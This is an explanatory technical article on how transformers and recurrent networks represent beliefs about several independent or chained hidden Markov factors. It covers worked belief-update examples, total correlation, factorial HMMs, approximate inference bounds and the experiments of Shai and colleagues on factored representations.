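Suppose there are N factors and factor n has a latent space of d_n dimensions, where d_n is the number of hidden states if the factor is an HMM. A joint belief over all the factors can vary in (d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N) − 1 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each factor vary in (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1). For five three-state factors, this is 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions for the joint belief and 5 × 2 = 10 for the separate beliefs. With ten such factors, the numbers are 59,048 and 20.

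A linear map leads from the joint representation to the factored one. To get the belief about factor 1, one adds up the joint probabilities over all states of the other factors. This is the marginal of factor 1, and it is linear because it only involves adding entries. The map then drops the one redundant number in each marginal and writes what remains for each factor into coordinates of its own, which places the factors in orthogonal subspaces. For two two-state factors, Shai and colleagues use the coordinates

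u = (η₁(1) − η₁(2))/2 and v = (η₂(1) − η₂(2))/2,

so every belief becomes a point in a square with sides from −1/2 to 1/2.

The factored map loses no information on product states, because multiplying the marginals recovers the joint belief, but this inverse is not linear. For two factors with two states each, the product states form a curved two-dimensional surface inside the tetrahedron of joint beliefs. The surface passes through all four corners, so it spans all three dimensions. The factored map flattens it into the square.

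Because the map from joint to factored beliefs is linear, a linear probe can recover each factor's belief from either a joint or a factored representation. Finding the factors with a probe therefore doesn't show which representation a network has. The number of dimensions its activations occupy is better evidence.

### A worked example

Shai and colleagues illustrate the split with two copies of the Simple Nonunifilar Source, a small HMM with two states. Its two parameters p and q are both 1/2 here. From state 1 the process always emits 1, then stays or moves to state 2 with equal probability. From state 2 it either emits 0 and returns to state 1, or emits 1 and stays, again with equal probability. The matrices of each factor, row by row, are

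T^(0) = (0, 0), (1/2, 0) and T^(1) = (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1/2).

The stationary belief is (1/2, 1/2). Multiplying it by T^(1) gives (1/4, 1/2), which sums to 3/4 and normalises to (1/3, 2/3). The first rows of this table show how one factor's belief changes over a run of 1s.

| Sub-tokens read | Belief in states 1, 2 | Probability that the next sub-token is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | 2/3 |
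| 1 1 | 1/4, 3/4 | 5/8 |
| 1 1 1 | 1/5, 4/5 | 3/5 |
| any sequence ending in 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |

Suppose the first token is D, so both factors have emitted 1. Each factor's belief becomes (1/3, 2/3), and the tensor product gives (1/9, 2/9, 2/9, 4/9) for the pairs (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2).

The joint calculation agrees. The matrix T^(1) ⊗ T^(1) has the rows

(1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), (0, 1/4, 0, 1/4), (0, 0, 1/4, 1/4), (0, 0, 0, 1/4).

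Multiplying the starting belief (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) by it gives (1/16, 2/16, 2/16, 4/16). These entries sum to 9/16, which is both the probability of D and the product of the two factor normalisers, 3/4 × 3/4. Dividing by 9/16 gives (1/9, 2/9, 2/9, 4/9) again. In the factored representation, this belief is the point (−1/6, −1/6).

### Factors that influence each other

The factors need not be independent of each other. Suppose that factor 2's behaviour depends on the sub-token that factor 1 has just emitted. When factor 1 emits 1, factor 2 behaves as before. When factor 1 emits 0, factor 2's probability of emitting 0 from its state 2 drops from 1/2 to 1/4. The matrix for a token with sub-tokens z₁ and z₂ is then

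T₁^(z₁) ⊗ T₂^(z₂ | z₁).

The joint belief is still a tensor product, because the token fixes z₁ and therefore which matrix factor 2 used. The predictor applies that matrix to factor 2's belief without using the belief about factor 1's hidden state. After token B, for example, factor 1 is certainly in state 1 and factor 2's belief is (2/7, 5/7). After D, factor 2's belief is (1/3, 2/3), although factor 2 emitted a 1 both times. Over many sequences the two beliefs will be correlated, but for any one sequence the joint belief is their product.

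Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025) prove the general version of this in *From monoliths to modules*. They consider networks of transducers, which are processes with hidden states that turn a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs. Each transducer can depend on the outputs of those before it. If no influence runs in a loop, the matrix of the whole network is the tensor product of the matrices of its parts. The result covers a chain in which every factor depends on all the earlier ones, and also more complicated hierarchies.

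For the update to split, one factor can influence another only through the emitted tokens. If factor 2 instead copies factor 1's hidden state and the token does not reveal that state, the joint belief assigns probability only to pairs of equal states, while their shared value remains uncertain. Two separate beliefs, one for each factor, cannot represent this.

Even if every token matrix in a chain is a tensor product, the stationary distribution may not be a product state, because it averages over tokens that the predictor has not seen. In the chain above, the stationary distribution is (7, 9, 8, 8)/32. The first entry times the last (56/1024) does not equal the second times the third (72/1024), so the factors are slightly correlated before the first token. A predictor that starts from this belief needs the joint representation, at least for a while.

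Tensor-product updates never create a correlation, but they may take several tokens to remove one. In this chain, any token in which factor 1 emits 0 removes the correlation completely, because factor 1 is then certainly in state 1. A D only weakens it. The belief after a D is proportional to (7, 16, 15, 32), so the ratio (7 × 32)/(16 × 15) is 0.93, up from 0.78 before the token. A product state would have a ratio of 1. Shai and colleagues say that beliefs will generically approach product states. There are exceptions, such as factors whose states never change and whose tokens reveal nothing about them. An experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing a product state as the starting belief.

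### Independent dynamics are not enough

Two fair coins lie under separate cups. They stay still, and neither affects the other. The next token is "equal" if they show the same face and "different" if they don't. After "equal", the belief over (heads, heads), (heads, tails), (tails, heads) and (tails, tails) is (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2).

After the token reveals that the two coins match, each coin's marginal is still (1/2, 1/2), so a predictor that keeps only the marginals loses one bit of information. If a later token reveals that coin 1 shows heads, the full belief assigns probability 1 to heads on coin 2, while the separate marginals still assign it 1/2.

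The coins meet every ordinary condition for independence except the one on token matrices. The matrix for "equal" keeps the probabilities of the two matching pairs and sets the others to zero. It is the sum of two tensor products, one for "both heads" and one for "both tails", and such a sum is generally not a tensor product. The geometry gives the same result. The point (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2) is halfway between two corners of the tetrahedron that lie on the surface of product states, but it is not on that surface.

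Noise has a similar effect, and Shai and colleagues use it to make processes that almost factor. In the two-factor example with independent factors, suppose that the channel passes the token on correctly with probability 0.7 and otherwise replaces it with one of the other three, each with probability 0.1. The noisy matrix for an observed D is

0.7 T^(D) + 0.1 (T^(A) + T^(B) + T^(C)).

With the uniform starting belief, the four clean numerators are (1, 0, 0, 0)/16 for A, (1, 2, 0, 0)/16 for B, (1, 0, 2, 0)/16 for C and (1, 2, 2, 4)/16 for D. Their sum under these weights is (1.0, 1.6, 1.6, 2.8)/16, which normalises to (0.143, 0.229, 0.229, 0.400). The first entry times the last is 0.057, and the second times the third is 0.052. These products would be equal in a product state, so the belief is no longer a product state.

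The noise does not link the factors themselves, which run exactly as they did before. What links the beliefs about them is a shared doubt about whether the token is genuine. If it is, the predictor should adjust its beliefs about both factors, and if it isn't, it should adjust neither in that way. (The same happens when a predictor doesn't know which of several sources produced its tokens.)

### Measuring the loss

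The usual measure of how far a belief is from a product state is its total correlation. If η₁ to η_N are the marginals of the joint belief η, then

C(η) = Σ_s η(s) log₂ [η(s) / (η₁(s₁) η₂(s₂) … η_N(s_N))].

This is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, from the joint belief to the product of its marginals. It is zero only for a product state, and with two factors it equals their mutual information. For the coins, the joint belief gives two pairs probability 1/2 each, while the product of marginals gives each of them 1/4, so C = 1/2 × log₂ 2 + 1/2 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Among product states, the product of η's marginals has the smallest relative entropy from η, although a different product state may be nearer in ordinary distance.

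For the noisy version of the two-factor process, the first token gives these beliefs over the pairs (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2):

| First token | Belief without noise | Belief with noise | Total correlation with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.455, 0.182, 0.182, 0.182 | 0.033 bits |
| B | 0.333, 0.667, 0, 0 | 0.294, 0.471, 0.118, 0.118 | 0.007 bits |
| C | 0.333, 0, 0.667, 0 | 0.294, 0.118, 0.471, 0.118 | 0.007 bits |
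| D | 0.111, 0.222, 0.222, 0.444 | 0.143, 0.229, 0.229, 0.400 | 0.0003 bits |

The correlation is about a hundred times as strong after A as after D. A genuine A proves that both factors are in state 1, so the beliefs depend heavily on whether the A is genuine. D is the most common token and changes the beliefs much less, so a false D matters less.

If a predictor replaces its belief with the product of the marginals once and updates exactly from then on, its expected extra loss over all future tokens is at most the total correlation C. This is because the hidden state generates the future tokens through the same random process whichever belief the predictor starts with, and passing two distributions through the same process cannot increase the relative entropy between them. The extra loss on the next token alone can be far smaller than C. After a noisy A, the full belief gives another A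 a probability of 0.127, and the product of the marginals gives it 0.120. Averaged over all four possible tokens, the extra loss on the next token is about 0.0008 bits, while C is 0.033 bits. In this example, a network trained on such data would gain little from storing the correlation.

### Factorial hidden Markov models

In statistics, Ghahramani and Jordan (1997) studied this problem in *Factorial Hidden Markov Models*, which considers HMMs whose hidden state consists of several variables, each with its own transition matrix. Their motive was also to save space. An ordinary HMM needs 2³⁰ states to carry 30 bits of information about the past, but 30 binary variables can carry the same amount.

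In a factorial HMM the hidden variables are independent before the data arrive, but they become dependent once one conditions on the observations. This is the coin problem again. If g(x | s₁', s₂') is the probability of observation x in the new states, the entries of the token matrix are

P₁(s₁, s₁') P₂(s₂, s₂') g(x | s₁', s₂').

The two transition terms always separate, so the whole matrix is a tensor product if g also separates into a function of s₁' times a function of s₂'. This happens when x is a pair of sub-tokens that each depend on only one factor. In the model that Ghahramani and Jordan mainly use, however, x is Gaussian, and its mean is the sum of the factors' contributions. Its log-probability contains the square of that sum, which includes a product of the contributions, so g does not separate. Despite its name, a factorial HMM is therefore usually not conditionally independent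 in the sense of Shai and colleagues.

Exact inference takes much more computation as the number of hidden variables grows. For M variables with K values each, the best exact method that Ghahramani and Jordan describe takes a number of operations per observation that grows as M K^(M+1). They therefore tried approximations, including one that treats all hidden variables as independent given the data. On artificial data with three or five variables, models trained with this approximation predicted new sequences about as well as models trained with exact inference, with no statistically significant difference at any of the four problem sizes. That suggests that ignoring correlations between hidden variables often does little harm to predictions, but the results varied a lot between runs, and there were only fifteen sets of parameters per size. The approximation also uses later observations to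 estimate earlier states, which a next-token predictor can't do.

Exact methods have improved since then, but the basic difficulty remains. Barrios and Sgouralis (2026), in *Tensorized algorithms and scalable filtering methods*, arrange the joint belief as an array with one axis per factor and apply each factor's transition matrix along its own axis, so they never build the joint transition matrix. For five three-state factors, one transition then takes 5 × 3 × 243 = 3,645 multiplications instead of 243² = 59,049, but the belief still has 243 entries. Only a belief that stays a product state can be updated with five separate 3 × 3 matrices, which takes 45 multiplications.

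### Discarding correlations at every step

If the token matrices are not tensor products, a predictor can still force its belief into factored form. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 1998) proposes doing this at every step. The method starts from a product state, applies the exact update, and replaces the result with the product of its marginals. It is designed for systems such as motorway traffic, where the parts affect each other weakly through their hidden states. In such systems, all the variables can become correlated within two or three steps, even if each one directly affects only a few others.

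Boyen and Koller showed that the errors don't pile up if the process is random enough. To measure how much two hidden states' futures overlap, we take the smaller of their two probabilities of moving to each possible next state, and add these up. The mixing rate γ is the lowest overlap between any two states. In Mess3 with x = 0.15, the rows for A and B are (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.7, 0.15), so γ = 0.45.

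Boyen and Koller proved that a transition multiplies the relative entropy between two beliefs by at most 1 − γ. Conditioning on an observation does not increase it on average. If each projection adds an error of at most ε, the expected total after any number of steps is therefore at most

ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε/γ.

With γ = 0.45, this is about 2.2ε, however long the sequence. The guarantee holds only on average, so the error can be large for a while after an unlikely sequence of observations. ε is also hard to find in practice, because finding it requires comparing the approximate belief with the exact one, which is usually impossible to compute.

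If the approximate belief is a product state, the mixing rate for independent factors is that of the slowest single factor, whatever correlations the true belief contains. Without that condition, the bound can be much weaker when there are many factors. Boyen and Koller consider N independent two-valued variables that each flip with probability δ. Each has a mixing rate of 2δ, but the rate for all of them together is at most (4δ)^(N/2). With δ = 0.05 and ten variables, the rate is 0.1 for each variable and less than 0.0004 for the whole. The worst case involves strong correlations, such as a belief that the variables are either all 0 or all 1, which can take a very long time to fade. Forcing the belief into factored form loses information, but it also makes old errors fade faster than the general bound guarantees.

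The guarantee is much weaker when the factors interact. If each factor depends on at most r factors and influences at most q, the rate in the bound drops to (γ/r)^q. For a traffic model with ten variables in two groups of five, Boyen and Koller calculated a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸, which would allow a total error 25 million times as large as ε. The error they measured averaged 0.0007 over a typical run, and the method was 15 times as fast as exact inference. The error depended heavily on how the variables were grouped. Across eight runs, it averaged 0.0006 with the two natural groups and 0.13 with three groups chosen without regard to the model's structure.

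The theory thus explains why errors stay bounded, but not why they are so small. Pfeffer (2006), in *Approximate Separability for Weak Interaction in Dynamic Systems*, calls the bounds "quite weak" and asks a different question: when are the marginals themselves correct, even if the joint belief is far from a product? His earlier paper, *Sufficiency, Separability and Temporal Probabilistic Models* (2001), has an answer for the case without observations. The marginals stay exact if the influences on a factor's next state Z add up, as in

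P(Z | X, Y) = λ P_X(Z | X) + (1 − λ) P_Y(Z | Y).

As with the coins, this no longer holds once there are observations, because learning about X from an observation of Y requires their joint distribution. In Pfeffer's simulations of small random models, the marginals nevertheless remained very accurate with observations. The models with the smallest errors were not those with the lowest total correlation. A predictor can therefore do well with separate beliefs even when the factors are correlated, so good predictions alone can't prove that a process factors.

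Projection also doesn't always save computation. Rimella and Whiteley (2019), in *Exploiting locality in high-dimensional Factorial Hidden Markov models*, point out that finding the exact marginals after an observation can take exponentially many operations, even if the prior belief was a product state. They instead update each group of factors using only the parts of the observation near it in the model's structure. Under conditions on how strongly the factors and observations interact, they prove error bounds that need not get worse as the number of factors grows.

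All these results concern algorithms that feed each approximate belief into the next update. A transformer need not do this, so Boyen and Koller's bound doesn't carry over directly. Their work does show that a factored belief can be a good approximation well outside the cases where it is exact.

### Finding the parts

So far the parts have been known in advance, but Boyd and colleagues also consider how to split a process when they are not. Their main test for observed streams, acausality, measures whether the past of one stream Y contains information about the future of another stream X beyond what X's own past contains. If it contains none, a transducer could produce Y from X. Their algorithm looks for the smallest set of streams that a transducer could produce from the remaining ones, separates that set as a module, and repeats the search on the rest. A second test also uses the hidden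 states, if they are available.

Combining the smallest optimal predictors of the modules provably gives the smallest optimal predictor of the whole process. The causal state of the whole process is then the list of the modules' causal states. Splitting the belief therefore keeps all the information needed for prediction without adding unnecessary distinctions.

The method has serious practical limits. Its tests require joint probabilities over long histories, which may be impossible to compute, and the split it finds may not be unique. Boyd and colleagues did not try it on data or trained networks. The theory also excludes feedback between modules and assumes that the observations already come as separate streams. In the experiments of Shai and colleagues, a network instead receives a single integer at each step and has to learn from the statistics of those integers that they have parts.

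## Experiments on whether transformers factor their beliefs

When every token matrix is a tensor product, separate beliefs and a joint belief predict equally well, so we can't tell from the mathematics which of the two a trained network will contain. The main evidence comes from experiments that Shai and colleagues released in February 2026 and presented later that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

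### Five processes behind one token

The data came from five factors running in parallel. Three were Mess3 processes with α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, the values in the worked example above. The other two were Bloch Walks, whose predictive vectors fill a disc. Their parameters allowed sub-token probabilities from 0.1 to 0.4, which gave stronger patterns than the range of 0.18 to 0.32 in the 2025 study.

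A Mess3 factor emits one of three sub-tokens and a Bloch Walk one of four, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations. Each combination has its own token. One way to number them is

x = z₁ + 3z₂ + 9z₃ + 27z₄ + 108z₅,

so that token 347 stands for the sub-tokens 2, 1, 2, 0, 3 and token 348 for 0, 2, 2, 0, 3. The network receives only the integer and looks up a separate learned vector for it, so it gains nothing from the fact that 347 and 348 are neighbours. Only the statistics of the sequences can reveal that the two tokens have their last three sub-tokens in common.

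The main model was a transformer with four layers, three attention heads per layer and a residual stream of width 120. It read sequences of eight tokens, of which there are about 10²¹, too many for it to memorise. It was trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that often pushes networks towards simpler solutions, so any compression must have another cause.

### What the two representations predict

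For five factors of this size, a factored representation should occupy ten dimensions, arranged as five planes at right angles to each other. A joint representation should occupy 242 dimensions.

The other 232 dimensions would hold products of deviations from two or more factors. This follows from writing each factor's vector as its average plus a deviation with two free numbers, then multiplying out the tensor product. Ten of the resulting coordinates involve a single factor, 40 involve two, 80 involve three, 80 involve four, and 32 involve all five. For a product state, the ten single-factor coordinates determine all the others.

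Shai and colleagues counted how many principal components account for 95 per cent of the variance in the activations after the last layer. The correct joint vectors need 135 components and the correct factored vectors need 10. The main network has a width of 120, so it could not represent 135 components. The stronger test is therefore a control network of width 480, which could have held the complete joint representation.

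They also fitted a linear probe to each factor's predictive vector, though such a probe works on either representation. To find where each factor's information lies, they used a procedure called vary-one. They fixed the sub-token sequences of four factors, let the fifth vary, and subtracted the average activation, which removes the contribution of the four fixed factors. They repeated this for many fixed sequences, pooled the results and applied PCA. The leading components span a candidate subspace for the fifth factor.

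To compare two such subspaces, they used the angles θᵢ between them:

overlap = (1/d) Σᵢ cos² θᵢ,

where d is the dimension of the smaller subspace. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 if one contains the other. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise at right angles have an overlap of 0.5.

### Results with independent factors

The probe recovered all five geometries, which were three fractals and two discs. Before training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the activations. This number dropped below ten early in training, then rose slightly and settled at 11 while the loss kept falling slowly. Shai and colleagues found the same pattern at width 480, and with contexts of 33 and 101 tokens.

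The vary-one results agree with this, though less neatly. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, while the pooled data from all five needed 12. In the untrained network, each factor's activity had spread over nearly the same directions as the others'. Shai and colleagues treat the near-match between 14 and 12 as a sign of orthogonality, but dimensions can add up without it. For example, two lines that meet at 45 degrees span a plane, so their dimensions add up to the plane's two.

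The overlap measure, which is a proper test, fell markedly over training for all ten pairs of factors, but only in the first two components of each subspace. Those two components also contained most of the predictive geometry. The Bloch Walk factors were more spread out, and it took up to four components to explain 95 per cent of their variance. Roughly, the result is five nearly orthogonal planes with some weaker activity around them.

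This result also changes the strong version of the belief account, in which a single linear map recovers the whole belief. Most coordinates of the joint belief are products of the ten basic ones, and no linear map can compute products. If the activity lies in those ten dimensions, the network linearly stores a separate belief for each factor, and these together contain all the information in the joint belief, but it does not store the joint belief itself linearly.

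### Twelve directions in the token embedding

The factoring begins before the first layer. The embedding matrix, which holds the learned vector for each token, could have had up to 120 significant directions, but after training it had about 12. It showed no such structure before training.

We would expect 12 dimensions if each token's vector were a sum of five parts, one per sub-token. A Mess3 factor has three possible sub-tokens, whose vectors form a triangle and so differ in two dimensions. A Bloch Walk factor has four, whose vectors form a tetrahedron and so differ in three. Three Mess3 factors and two Bloch Walk factors therefore give 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions. Shai and colleagues confirmed that the leading directions of the embedding sort the tokens by their sub-tokens.

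So the embedding has two more dimensions than the factored belief, one for each Bloch Walk. The update rule suggests a use for them. Sub-tokens 0 and 1 push b_z up or down, and sub-tokens 2 and 3 do the same to b_x. Two dimensions are enough to encode these pushes, with the four sub-tokens at the corners of a square. A 0 or a 1 also reverses the sign of the accumulated b_x, and a 2 or a 3 reverses that of b_z. An exact update must therefore distinguish the two pairs to correct the effect of earlier tokens, and a third dimension separates them.

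### Factors in a chain

In the second experiment, each factor's behaviour depended on the sub-token that the factor before it had just emitted. The second and third Mess3 factors switched among three settings, including one with x = 0.5, in which the process never stays in the same state. The Bloch Walks switched among three or four settings.

As in the two-factor chain above, separate beliefs are enough for exact prediction, even though they are correlated across sequences. A network that could separate only statistically independent parts would have had trouble with this process, but the trained transformer settled at ten dimensions, and the probe again recovered all five geometries.

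The vary-one procedure doesn't work on a chain, since an experimenter can't vary one factor without disturbing the ones after it. Shai and colleagues propose instead taking the directions the linear probe uses for each factor. They point out that a probe can be accurate even if those directions overlap, so its accuracy doesn't show whether they are orthogonal.

### Noise that links the factors

The third experiment made the factored representation inexact by adding noise that correlates the beliefs about the factors. As in the noisy two-factor example above, a channel replaced each token, with probability ε, by another chosen at random. Shai and colleagues trained networks at eight noise levels between ε = 0 and ε = 0.5.

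At every noise level, the activations first collapsed to about ten dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. For ε up to 0.05, they stayed close to the noise-free result for the rest of training. For ε of 0.1 or more, the variance gradually spread over more dimensions, and at high noise the final networks' representations clearly departed from the factored form. Even then, their variance was distributed more like that of the factored representation than that of the joint one.

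Shai and colleagues call the factored solution a "representational attractor", which networks learn quickly and move away from only if the loss keeps penalizing it. They conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, even when it makes predictions less accurate.

### Recurrent networks

The researchers repeated the independent-factor experiment with plain recurrent networks and LSTMs. Linear maps recovered the five geometries in all of them. The smallest recurrent network, with width 32, matched the transformer's dimension count. The variance was more spread out at width 64, and in the LSTM it was already more spread out at width 32. A recurrent network of width 256 was wide enough to hold the joint representation, but its representation was still closer to the factored one.

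| Vectors measured | Data | Dimensions for 95 per cent of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct joint vectors | independent factors | 135 |
| Correct factored vectors | independent factors | 10 |
| Transformer, width 120, untrained | independent factors | about 100 |
| Transformer, width 120, trained | independent factors | 11 |
| Transformer, width 120, trained | chain of factors | 10 |
| Recurrent network, width 32, trained | independent factors | about 10 |
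| Recurrent network, width 64, trained | independent factors | about 16 |

Factoring therefore doesn't depend on attention, though something about the transformer or its training makes it sharper. Shai and colleagues leave the reason open.

*Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) suggests that training a network's recurrent connections helps it represent hidden variables separately. The study compared recurrent networks on a task in which evidence about several such variables accumulates. The fully trained network still represented the variables separately at the end of each trial. In an echo-state network, where training changes only the input and output connections, the representations had become entangled by the end.

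### Is this an inductive bias?

An inductive bias is usually a preference among solutions that fit the data equally well. The noise-free experiments are evidence of such a bias, because joint and factored beliefs give the same predictions there and the networks learned the smaller, factored form even when they had room for the larger one. In the noise experiments, the factored solution fits the data worse, and the networks with the most noise eventually moved away from it. These experiments directly show the order in which the networks learned the solutions, and several explanations of that order don't require a preference for factored solutions.

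The simplest explanation is that gradient descent learns whatever reduces the loss most. In a small calculation with ε = 0.2, the first token changes the belief about a Mess3 factor from (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) to about (0.547, 0.227, 0.227), which gives 0.14 bits of information about the factor's state. The correlation that the same token creates between two Mess3 factors is only 0.0015 bits, about ninety times less. With ε = 0.5, the figures are 0.055 and 0.0037 bits, a ratio of about fifteen. Correlations can build up over a longer sequence, but a learner that took the largest gains first would still learn the separate beliefs early and the correlations late. It would also gain more by expanding at high noise, as the networks did.

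Independent evidence suggests that networks learn in roughly this order. Barez and colleagues review findings that networks trained by gradient descent learn low-order statistics, such as the frequencies of single tokens and pairs, before more complicated ones. *Position* (2026), a position paper on training dynamics, cautions that the bias may instead be towards patterns that occur often in the training data, which happen to be the simple ones. Either bias would produce the early collapse to ten dimensions. To distinguish these explanations from a bias towards factoring, one could train networks on a process in which tracking a correlation between factors improves prediction more than tracking the factors' separate states. If the networks still factored first, the case for a preference for factoring would be much stronger.

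A second problem with measuring variance is that a feature's share of the variance can differ from how much the network uses it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify inputs by two features, an easy linear one and a hard nonlinear one. It got both right on new data, and its output layer used both in the same way. Yet in the layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent. This was partly because the network learned the easy feature first, and the gap narrowed when the researchers trained it on the hard feature first. The paper reports similar biases in transformers.

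Correlations between factors are nonlinear and learned late, so a network might well store them in directions with little variance. Counting only the dimensions needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance could miss them. This matters for the claim that networks keep the factored form at low noise, though not much for the noise-free experiments, where there are no correlations worth storing. Loss would be a better test of that claim than variance, because a network that beats the best possible factored predictor must be using correlations, however few dimensions it appears to occupy.

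The output layer offers another explanation, though it rests on reasoning rather than experiment. A perfect predictor's output scores are the log-probabilities of the tokens, up to a constant. When the factors are independent, each log-probability is a sum of five terms, one per factor. The scores for all 432 tokens therefore vary in 12 dimensions, by the same count as for the embedding, however the network computes them. One of the three dimensions in each Bloch Walk varies only slightly, so ten of the 12 dimensions are large and two are small.

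Those scores are a linear function of the final residual stream, apart from its rescaling. Any network that predicts this process well must therefore have about these twelve dimensions after the last layer, and the output doesn't need any others. Shai and colleagues made their main measurements there. A count of 11 shows that the network doesn't carry many extra dimensions to its output, but it's weak evidence about how the network tracks beliefs in earlier layers. Intermediate layers would be a better place to count, because later positions can use their activations.

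The same reasoning complicates the noise results. Let q(x) be the probability of token x before the noise. The probability of observing x is then

(1 − ε) q(x) + ε (1 − q(x))/431.

Even if q(x) is a product of five factors, the logarithm of this expression isn't a sum of five terms. A predictor that kept only separate beliefs would still need extra dimensions at the output to get its scores right. The late expansion could therefore reflect better scores, stored correlations, or both. The early collapse could come partly from the softmax, since a sum of five terms is the easiest thing for the output layer to produce. The recurrent networks also learned to predict the next token, so their results don't rule out this explanation.

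*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives conditions under which next-token training makes a softmax model's representations linearly related to the log-probabilities of hidden concepts. One condition is that the context leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts. Mess3 doesn't meet this condition because the belief in any state can never exceed 0.875, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to these experiments.

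The size of the initial weights may also matter. In a later experiment, reported in *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai found that clean low-dimensional representations emerge best when the weights start small. They suggest that small weights may favour a regime in which training reshapes a network's features instead of mostly reusing random ones. If so, the bias comes partly from the training recipe and not only from the architecture, although the 2026 paper describes it as an "inductive bias of the architecture".

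The design of the data also made factoring easier than it might be elsewhere. Each token determines all of its sub-tokens, so a network that has learned which tokens share a sub-token can tell exactly what each factor emitted. A word in a text rarely identifies the separate things that influenced it so clearly. As Shai and colleagues acknowledge, each factor's predictive vector also corresponds one-to-one to the probabilities of its next sub-token. The results therefore have the same ambiguity as those of the original Mess3 experiment, because a network that represented only its next prediction, factor by factor, would pass the same tests.

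The experiment by Ray and colleagues avoids this last weakness, though it concerns a different kind of composition. Each sequence came from one of two Mess3 processes with different settings, and the network had to infer which. The belief varies in five dimensions, while the next-token distribution varies in only two. A linear map from the residual stream recovered the full belief on new contexts with an R² of about 0.985, compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network. This makes it more plausible that the five-factor networks would also store more than the next-token distribution if the process required it. A direct test would use a five-factor process built from something like RRXOR, where different beliefs give the same next-token prediction.

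No independent replication or direct critique of the factoring experiments appears to have come out by early December 2026. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) extends the earlier work by studying how belief representations change with scale, but it uses a single Mess3 process, so it provides no evidence about factoring.

### The fractured-representation hypothesis

Shai and colleagues write that their results give reason for "representational optimism", a term they take from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which argues for the opposite. Kumar and colleagues doubt that good performance implies good internal structure. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce fractured, entangled representations, where fractured means that knowledge of one thing is split into several disconnected pieces,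 and entangled means that things that should be independent interfere with each other.

Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The first is from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Each Picbreeder image is drawn by a small network that turns a pixel's coordinates into a colour, so the activity of every neuron can also be displayed as an image. Kumar and colleagues made the second network by giving a copy of the first new random weights and training it by gradient descent to draw the skull.

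The two pictures look identical, but the networks differ inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and changing a single weight can alter one feature, such as the height of the mouth. The trained copy has no symmetry before the output layer, and changing any weight distorts the whole image. The disorder remained when the researchers tried a different choice of axes.

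Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is more suggestive than conclusive. For example, GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They point out that this could mean the model had unified its arithmetic, or only that its separate pieces of arithmetic now covered more cases.

The five-factor transformers look very different from the trained skull network. Their nearly orthogonal planes are the opposite of entanglement. The vary-one results are also evidence against fracture, because the procedure pools data from many settings of the other four factors. If the network used different directions for the same factor in each setting, the pooled data would fill many more dimensions.

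The two results are compatible, however, because the networks had very different training data. The skull network had to fit a single picture, and it could do so without using the symmetry. The five-factor transformer was trained on each sub-token in combination with every possible value of the others, so learning separate rules for each combination would have been very inefficient. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture mainly where data are sparse, and they leave open whether more examples would unify a representation. The factoring experiments suggest that more examples can do this, at least when the parts recombine freely and the data cover all the combinations.

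In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 using a limited set of examples. It fitted those examples in less than 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve the problems it had not seen, and regular patterns formed gradually in its activity along the way. In the five-factor experiments, by contrast, the orderly representation came first. One likely reason is that a network can memorise a limited set of sums but not 10²¹ sequences.

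Sheppard and colleagues then added a second network that rewards the first for activity that is easy to compress. With it, the median transformer solved the unseen problems in about a twelfth of the steps. They also reproduced the fractured result for a Picbreeder butterfly, and the same method made the trained network's activity more regular. Gradient descent can therefore produce orderly representations in these tasks, but conventional training produces them late or not at all.

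Other work suggests that the contrast in the skull experiment has several causes. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found that networks trained by gradient descent could develop partly orderly features, but only with particular depths and patterns of connection. They tested simple feed-forward networks, not transformers. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with AI models choosing the images. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the one Kumar and colleagues trained, but it didn't divide neatly into features such as eyes and mouth. According to the same paper, the original comparison changed both the search method and the freedom to alter the network's wiring at once.

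Another difference is that Shai and colleagues examined activations, while much of the evidence for fracture comes from changing weights. A network could keep its beliefs in separate planes and still compute them with redundant weights that affect several beliefs at once. One could test for this by changing the weights of a five-factor transformer one at a time and checking whether each change disturbs the belief about one factor or several.

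## The view that attention only approximates the update

A transformer with a single attention layer can't apply the belief update token by token, even if the belief splits into factors. Piotrowski and colleagues argue that attention in such a network uses a simpler method they call constrained belief updating, which starts from the stationary belief and adds one correction for each token in the context. The MLP then moves the result towards the exact belief.

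The corrections don't depend on each other, so the network can compute the sum for every position at once. "Parallel" here means across positions, whereas the factored update runs in parallel across factors.

### One correction for each token

Each value vector in the first layer depends on a single position. Simplex (2025) therefore describes the constrained update as what the belief should be if it can only be computed by adding up contributions from single positions.

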